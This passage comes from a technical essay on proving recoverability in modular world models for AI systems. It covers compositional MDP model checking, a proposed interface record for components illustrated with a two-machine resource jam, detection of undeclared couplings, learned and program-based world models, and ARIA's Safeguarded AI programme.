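- If *that* is so, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 0.7.

Together, these contracts prove that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7 for all permitted parameter values. This bound need not be multiplied by 0.8, because the receiver's 0.7 already allows for failed broadcasts.

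### Markov decision processes with entrances and exits

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, a controller chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to build large MDPs from smaller ones using *string diagrams*, a graphical notation from category theory. Each part has entrances and exits. Designers can connect one part's exits to another's entrances, place parts side by side, or loop an exit back to an entrance.

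The process is always in exactly one part. This suits a robot that moves from room to room, but not two machines that run at the same time and share events, unless the designer puts both inside one part. Watanabe and colleagues leave parallel composition out of their method and expect it would need much more information about each part.

For each part and each fixed policy of the controller, their program calculates the probability of leaving through each exit and the expected reward collected on the way. It then combines these results to find the best expected reward for the whole process. It solved models with about $10^8$ positions in 6 to 130 seconds, partly by reusing results for identical parts. But the method assumes that the whole process ends with probability 1 under every policy, which is what an engineer would want to prove if ending stands for recovery.

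*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to recoverability. Its method checks whether a controller can make the process visit recovered states infinitely often with probability 1. This is possible exactly when, under some policy, every state the process can reach has a path to a recovered state. The check can therefore succeed even if the model contains a trap, as long as the controller can avoid it.

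Suppose a robot moves through a warehouse and counts as recovered when it is at a charger. A policy for one room is usable if the robot can always still reach an exit or a charger. For each usable policy, the check needs only two facts: which exits the robot might take, and whether it might visit a charger on the way. A policy that might lead through either of two doors must be rejected if one of them opens onto a staircase where the robot could fall, because which door the robot takes is random.

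A room with many exits can have exponentially many possible sets of exits. van der Vegt and colleagues avoid listing them all:

1. Treat every entrance as acceptable.
2. For each entrance, find the least restrictive usable policy whose exits all lead to acceptable entrances.
3. Remove every entrance from which these policies provide no path to a recovered state.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

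One policy per entrance is enough, because choosing at random between two usable policies gives another usable policy that can reach everything either of them can. The algorithm takes polynomial time.

We need more information to calculate how likely recovery is. A part's designer may not know which exit the rest of the system needs, and different policies may favour different exits. In an example from *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024), one policy reaches two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another reaches the same exits with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Their program therefore calculates upper and lower bounds on the whole range of trade-offs, which allows it to handle models with billions of states.

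Small errors in these bounds can become large when parts form a loop. Suppose each visit to a repair bay fixes a machine with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, sends it back for another attempt with probability 0.99, and otherwise destroys it. The probability that the machine is eventually fixed is then between

$$\frac{0.001}{1-0.99} = 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.009}{1-0.99} = 0.9.$$

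An uncertainty of 0.008 about one visit becomes 0.8 about the outcome. The machine is unrecoverable throughout this range because every visit might destroy it.

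## What a modular world model would have to expose

Most learned world models predict what happens next from a state and an action. That may be enough for planning, but checking recoverability component by component requires more information about each one. An *interface record* could hold this information in eight entries.

1. **Shared events, variables and resources.** The record lists everything through which the component can affect others or be affected by them, and how many users each resource can serve at once. If an item is missing, the program composes the wrong system, and every later check is about that system. The entries must also mean the same thing to every component. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, contracts are not enough if the interfaces do not preserve the meanings they rely on. For example, camera software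 might report a crane as free when its hook is empty, while a scheduler takes "free" to mean that nobody has reserved it.

2. **May and must moves.** Without this distinction, a check either overlooks optional failures or relies on repairs that a supplier could leave out. It also makes it safer to include doubtful transitions in a model. If they are may moves, the check looks at where they lead but never counts them as a way back.

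3. **Who chooses each move.** This can be the AI system, another component or nature. Without this entry, the cash machine whose customers only withdraw would pass the check. A program that designs a supervisor could also "solve" the problem by forbidding a machine to fail.

4. **The recovered states, and whether the component can stay in them.** Two pumps that take turns being idle each recover, but never together. Staged proofs need this entry too, because the first component has to stay recovered while the next one recovers.

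5. **What recovery needs from other components, and what it withholds from them.** A list of needs is not enough. In the two-resource example, both machines need both resources, whatever order they take them in. The version that jams differs only in what each machine holds while it waits.

6. **Which futures can become impossible.** The record states which events can permanently rule out which later ones. Without this entry, a program might merge a machine that can still be repaired with one that cannot.

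7. **An invariant and a rank.** A verifier can do without these, but it may then have to search the joint states. If no suitable local ranks exist, the record could describe the component's part in a staged proof instead.

8. **An error bound and the region where it holds.** Without this entry, a proof about the model implies nothing about the world. An ordinary bound on prediction error is too weak. If a model gives a repair a probability of 0.0001 and the true probability is zero, the model predicts almost perfectly but may be wrong about recoverability. The bound therefore has to cover which transitions exist, as well as how likely they are.

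### The record for machine A

In the two-resource example, machine A fails, takes r1 and then r2, and releases both when its repair is done. Its record could be as follows.

| Entry | Machine A |
|---|---|
| Shared events and resources | *take r1*, *take r2*, *finish and release*; r1 and r2 can each serve one user |
| May and must moves | *fail* is a may move, the other three are must moves |
| Who chooses | nature chooses *fail*, A's repair program chooses the rest |
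| Recovered states | A0; A can stay there, but nature may end the stay |
| Needs | in A1, r1 is free or can become free; in A2, r2 is free or can become free while A keeps r1 |
| Withholds | r1 in A2 and A3, r2 in A3 |
| Impossible futures | after taking r1, A cannot release it without first taking r2 |
| Invariant | A holds r1 exactly when it is in A2 or A3, and r2 exactly when it is in A3 |
| Rank | A0: 0, A1: 3, A2: 2, A3: 1 |
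| Error bound and region | exact while both resources work and only A and B use them |

Machine B's record is the same with r1 and r2 swapped. A program can find the possible jam by comparing the two records. In state A2, machine A withholds r1 and needs r2, while in state B2, machine B withholds r2 and needs r1. The program then only has to check whether the machines can be in those two states at the same time.

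Whether the system is recoverable depends on who decides when each machine takes a resource. If each machine's own repair program decides, the system is unrecoverable. If one AI system decides for both machines, it can prevent the jam by finishing one repair before starting the other.

### When both records omit the resources

Suppose whoever wrote the two records did not know that the machines share a crane and test rig. Neither record mentions r1 or r2, so every event is local. In the model, all 16 joint states are recoverable, including (A2, B2), because A's next step is always available.

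Every method now wrongly classifies the system as recoverable. The stepwise check reduces each machine to a single recovered state. The sum of the ranks can decrease from every state except (A0, B0). The contracts have no assumptions that could fail. The proof is valid for the model, but the real workshop can still jam. More accurate models of the individual machines would not help, because each model is already exact whenever the other machine is in its normal state.

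*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a planner may find no violations in the model and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

An omission from only one of the records is easier to notice. If A's record lists r1 and r2 but B's does not, a program can flag that two resources with limited capacity each have only one listed user.

### Looking for undeclared couplings

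The faulty model includes three joint states that the real workshop can never enter, because both machines would hold the same resource. Engineers could notice that these states never appear in the logs, but this may take a long time. Suppose each machine spends 1% of its time holding both resources. If the machines were independent, both would do so at once only 0.01% of the time, so the state's absence from a few thousand observations would be weak evidence that it is impossible.

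Refused moves can give an earlier warning. According to its record, B can always take r2 after a failure. The first time B tries this while A is using r2, the move is refused, which contradicts the record even if the delay is harmless. The logs have to include refused moves for anyone to notice the contradiction.

This would not work for the two plants that need each other to restart. P's restart fails only when Q is down too, and then neither plant can ever restart. Engineers would get no warning before the accident, so they would have to test a double shutdown deliberately, with some temporary way to start one of the plants.

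Random tests can miss a rule that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that language models write to simulate games. In one game, a tie-breaking rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A model without this rule matched the real game on every move in the random test games. But a planner using that model won 40.4% of its games, while a planner using the correct rules won 49.5%.

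If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, the probability that none of *N* independent games triggers it is $(1-r)^N$. For *r* = 0.025, this is about 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm by multiplying this probability by the harm that not knowing the rule would cause. Undeclared couplings that matter only after a double failure are likely to be rarely triggered and very harmful to miss.

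Deliberately chosen tests can find faults that random ones miss. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a model had to infer hidden information from what a player could see. It passed 8,156 checks drawn from random play, yet the planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault, as did a search for counterexamples that examined only 17 states. For the workshop, the equivalent would be to make repairs overlap on purpose.

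Examples alone may not be enough to repair the model. The language models that Aguilar Martín tested encoded the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one, even from examples chosen to show its effect. Adding the missing rule to the written rules worked better. Somebody may likewise have to recognise an undeclared coupling and write it down.

### Splitting a world model into modules

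Statistics can also show which parts of a model belong together. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) treats each part of a world model as a *transducer*, a machine with memory that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The input and the current memory state determine the probabilities of each output and of the next memory state.

Two transducers are composed when the second receives both the input and the output of the first. The joint memory then consists of both memories, and the probability of a joint step is the product of the individual probabilities. Larger networks work the same way, except that each transducer may read only the outputs of earlier ones, so there is no feedback.

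Boyd and colleagues' main contribution is a way to reverse this process. To test whether outputs *Y* with memory *R* form a module driven by inputs *X*, they calculate the following quantity for each time *t* and add up the results:

$$I\big[\,R_{>t},\,Y_{\ge t}\;;\;R_{<t},\,Y_{<t},\,X_{<t}\;\big|\;R_t,\,X_{\ge t}\,\big].$$

*I*, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the past reveals about the module's future beyond what its present memory and future inputs already reveal. They call the sum *intransducibility* and prove that it is zero exactly when *X* can drive *Y* through *R*. The algorithm looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that passes this test and that the rest of the model can run without. It removes this group as a module and repeats the search on what is left.

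Their example is a solar-powered Mars rover that receives motor and heater commands:

1. Navigation comes out first, because the camera images depend on the commands only through the rover's position.
2. The battery cannot be separated from the heating, because its efficiency depends on temperature and the heater depends on its charge. Together they pass the test and become one module.
3. The weather is a separate module, because no command affects it. Only the commands themselves are left.

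A second measure, *acausality*, does not require access to the memory. It tests whether past outputs help predict future inputs beyond what past inputs alone can predict. If they do, the supposed inputs cannot simply be driving the outputs.

The restriction to networks without feedback lets a staged proof go through the modules in order, because no module has to wait for a later one. But the couplings that most often destroy recoverability are circular. In the two-resource example, neither machine comes before the other, so the method would put both in the same module. The method can show which parts need a joint check, but it does not make that check any smaller.

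The rover's battery and heating could have the same problem as the two plants. A flat battery stops the heater, and the cold then makes the battery less efficient. Whether the rover can recover depends on the module that the method cannot divide. The AI system creates another loop because it reads the voltage before deciding whether to heat.

The method needs statistics about long histories, which can be impossible to compute, and Boyd and colleagues have not yet tested it on real or trained world models. Like random testing, it can miss a coupling that takes effect only after a double failure if the data contain no double failures.

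### Accurate predictions can hide a dead end

A world model can predict every observation with exactly the right probability and still give the wrong answer about recoverability. Suppose that one failure in ten silently destroys a machine, and that otherwise each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. An observer sees only whether each attempt succeeds. After *k* unsuccessful attempts, the probability that the machine is destroyed is

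$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^k}.$$

The probability that a failure is permanent is about 0.47 after three failed repair attempts and 0.99 after ten, but it never reaches 1. A model that uses this probability as its state therefore always gives the next attempt some chance of success. Every state in the model has a path to repair, so AG EF *recovered* is true of the model even though one failure in ten is permanent.

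Boyd and colleagues prove that composing the smallest perfect predictors of two modules gives the smallest perfect predictor of the whole. Composition therefore does not remove this blind spot, so the record needs a separate entry for futures that can become impossible.

Learned models can also lose this information because their training does not require them to keep it. Wang and colleagues explain that some models keep only the information needed to predict rewards. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting rewards but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

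Some models err by making every transition possible. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) builds world models for Atari games from hundreds of small programs written by a language model. One program might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player. Each program's prediction is turned into a probability distribution with enough noise that no outcome has probability zero. If every state can follow every other, a recoverability check always passes. If the noisy transitions instead count only as may moves, the check will probably fail, because the model can then reach any dead end, including ones that do not exist in the game.

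Piriyakulkij and colleagues reduce this problem with hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, their planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with the constraints and two of nine without them. Next-step prediction accuracy was almost the same, at 31% with the constraints and 30% without. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that next-step accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model correctly represents what is possible.

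### Learned models made of objects or programs

Object-based world models learn a separate description, called a *slot*, for each object in a scene. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these models assume the environment divides cleanly into objects, and that the computation needed to model interactions between pairs of objects grows with the square of the number of objects. Some important parts of an interface, such as a power supply or a permission, may not be visible objects.

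Slots alone do not show how objects affect one another. *World-as-Graph* (2026) cites evidence that predictions based on slots may miss meaningful interactions, so it adds an explicit graph of relations. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model that learns objects and their interactions from images. A relation graph could be a first draft of the list of shared variables, but it would still have to distinguish an object that influences another from one that can block it.

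Program-based world models are closer to what a verifier needs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how language models now write world models as executable code, which people can inspect, replay and verify separately from the language model.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a person declares the variables, actions, rules and invariants, and a language model writes the program that computes each next state. The framework accepts the program if it runs on a set of test inputs without breaking an invariant. In all 24 test runs of 20 steps each, the accepted programs followed the true rules exactly. A language model that predicted each step directly made at least one mistake in every run.

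Acceptance shows only that a program satisfies the declared invariants on the test inputs. The framework accepted all the programs that a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote, although none handled every case correctly.

Two features of this format would need to change to allow a recoverability check. An illegal action does nothing, so a refused event looks the same as an event with no effect. Random events come from a seed, which makes runs repeatable, but a verifier would have to treat them as moves by nature.

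### Verifiable foundation world models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models that an agent could keep and reuse across many tasks. These models would represent how local behaviours combine, which invariants hold, and where the guarantees remain valid. The paper presents a research agenda rather than a working system, but it covers several entries of the record.

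In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would propose a specification and write a world model in the language of PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic systems. A model checker would look for errors, and the language model would revise the program. The agent would then act, collect new observations and repeat the cycle. PRISM suits this because its programs consist of modules that synchronise on shared events, and it can check recoverability.

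Delgrange's example of a delivery robot shows why an error bound needs a region of validity. After training mostly in a warehouse's main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that looks safe in its model. The model was never trained on the forklifts that use this route, so the verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification could be slow.

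### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. In the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes a common mathematical language for models that may be discrete or continuous, random or deterministic, and may contain neural networks. ARIA plans to define operators for composing such models and to build a library of composability results on when properties of the parts carry over to the whole. The thesis's reading list includes Capucci and Myers' framework for composing contracts.

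The planned software would store certificates next to the world models they certify, along with counterexamples when a certificate fails. A user could require a proof before a model is changed, and the software would recheck only what the change affects. One of the planned certificates, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, resembles a rank function for random systems. It bounds the probability of reaching a target without first entering a bad state.

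The programme originally had a separate strand for developing specialised AI systems that would use these tools, but ARIA cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this strand to the toolkit and extended its scope from physical control systems to software, hardware and other areas. According to Ammann, the programme also changed direction because international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely to come in time, so it now aims to make society more resilient.

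Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration. The thesis also includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare new observations with the model. Both could help find undeclared couplings.

The table compares this work with the interface record.

| Work | Entries it could help to fill | Main gap for recovery |
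|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues | shared variables | no feedback between modules |
| *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* | shared variables | no must moves or recovered states |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | impossible futures | the modules are rules, not components with their own states |
| Schwoebel and colleagues | variables, actions, invariants | no interfaces between components |
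| Delgrange | invariants, error bounds and their region | only a proposal so far |
| Ammann | certificates, rules for composition | no specific plans for recoverability |

None of this work has an entry for what a component withholds while it waits, which is the information that reveals the two-resource jam.

### Has anyone checked one?

A search of recent preprints found no case of anyone checking an AI system's modular world model for recoverability. The search did not cover the literature on planning or supervisory control. Control engineers have checked modular models of factories and cars, such as the BMW central locking system, and an AI system could in principle use models like these. But people wrote the factory and car models for verification, so their shared events and marked states were explicit from the start.

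Researchers who study AI agents usually measure recovery instead of proving that it is possible. Wang and colleagues define recoverability as the existence of a feasible and timely path from a degraded state to an acceptable one. They recommend that tests count a recovery only if the system returns to a declared safe set and an allowed operating mode within a stated time. Such tests show how often a system recovered in the situations tested, but they do not cover every reachable state.

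The closest work the search found was *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that have to learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. It saves and restores individual states in a simulator to test whether they are recoverable. This treats the simulator as a whole and does not use interfaces between components. The benchmark also tests whether AI models can recognise irreversible states in camera images. Vision-language models were almost useless at this when asked directly. A simple classifier trained on a vision model's internal representation did much better, so the representation contained the relevant information.

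### What AI can supply

Ammann's case for optimism is that AI systems can produce formal models and proofs on a scale that human teams cannot. The thesis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A small, separate program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. The same applies to invariants and ranks, which are often hard to find but much easier to check.

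Translating requirements into formal language is a weaker point. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their survey's main claims as very uncertain. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* identifies a related problem, the lack of meaningful abstractions that connect neural networks to formal reasoning.

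Undeclared couplings are harder to handle, because better proofs do not reveal them. If the records omit the crane and the test rig, a more capable AI system will still prove the false conclusion, only faster. Whether an interface is complete is an empirical question. AI could still help by reading designs and maintenance logs, suggesting couplings, and planning tests for double failures. *ScenicProver* (2025) offers a way to use the results, since it combines proofs about some components with test evidence about others, including black boxes. Its contracts use an extension of linear temporal logic, which describes individual runs, so they would need a further extension to express recoverability.

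Engineers can also restrict components, for example by using an operating system that limits programs to declared channels. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. With such a kernel, engineers can largely prove that an interface is complete relative to a model of the hardware. But the programs may still share a processor, power supply and cooling system, and someone has to show that the hardware model includes every such connection that matters.
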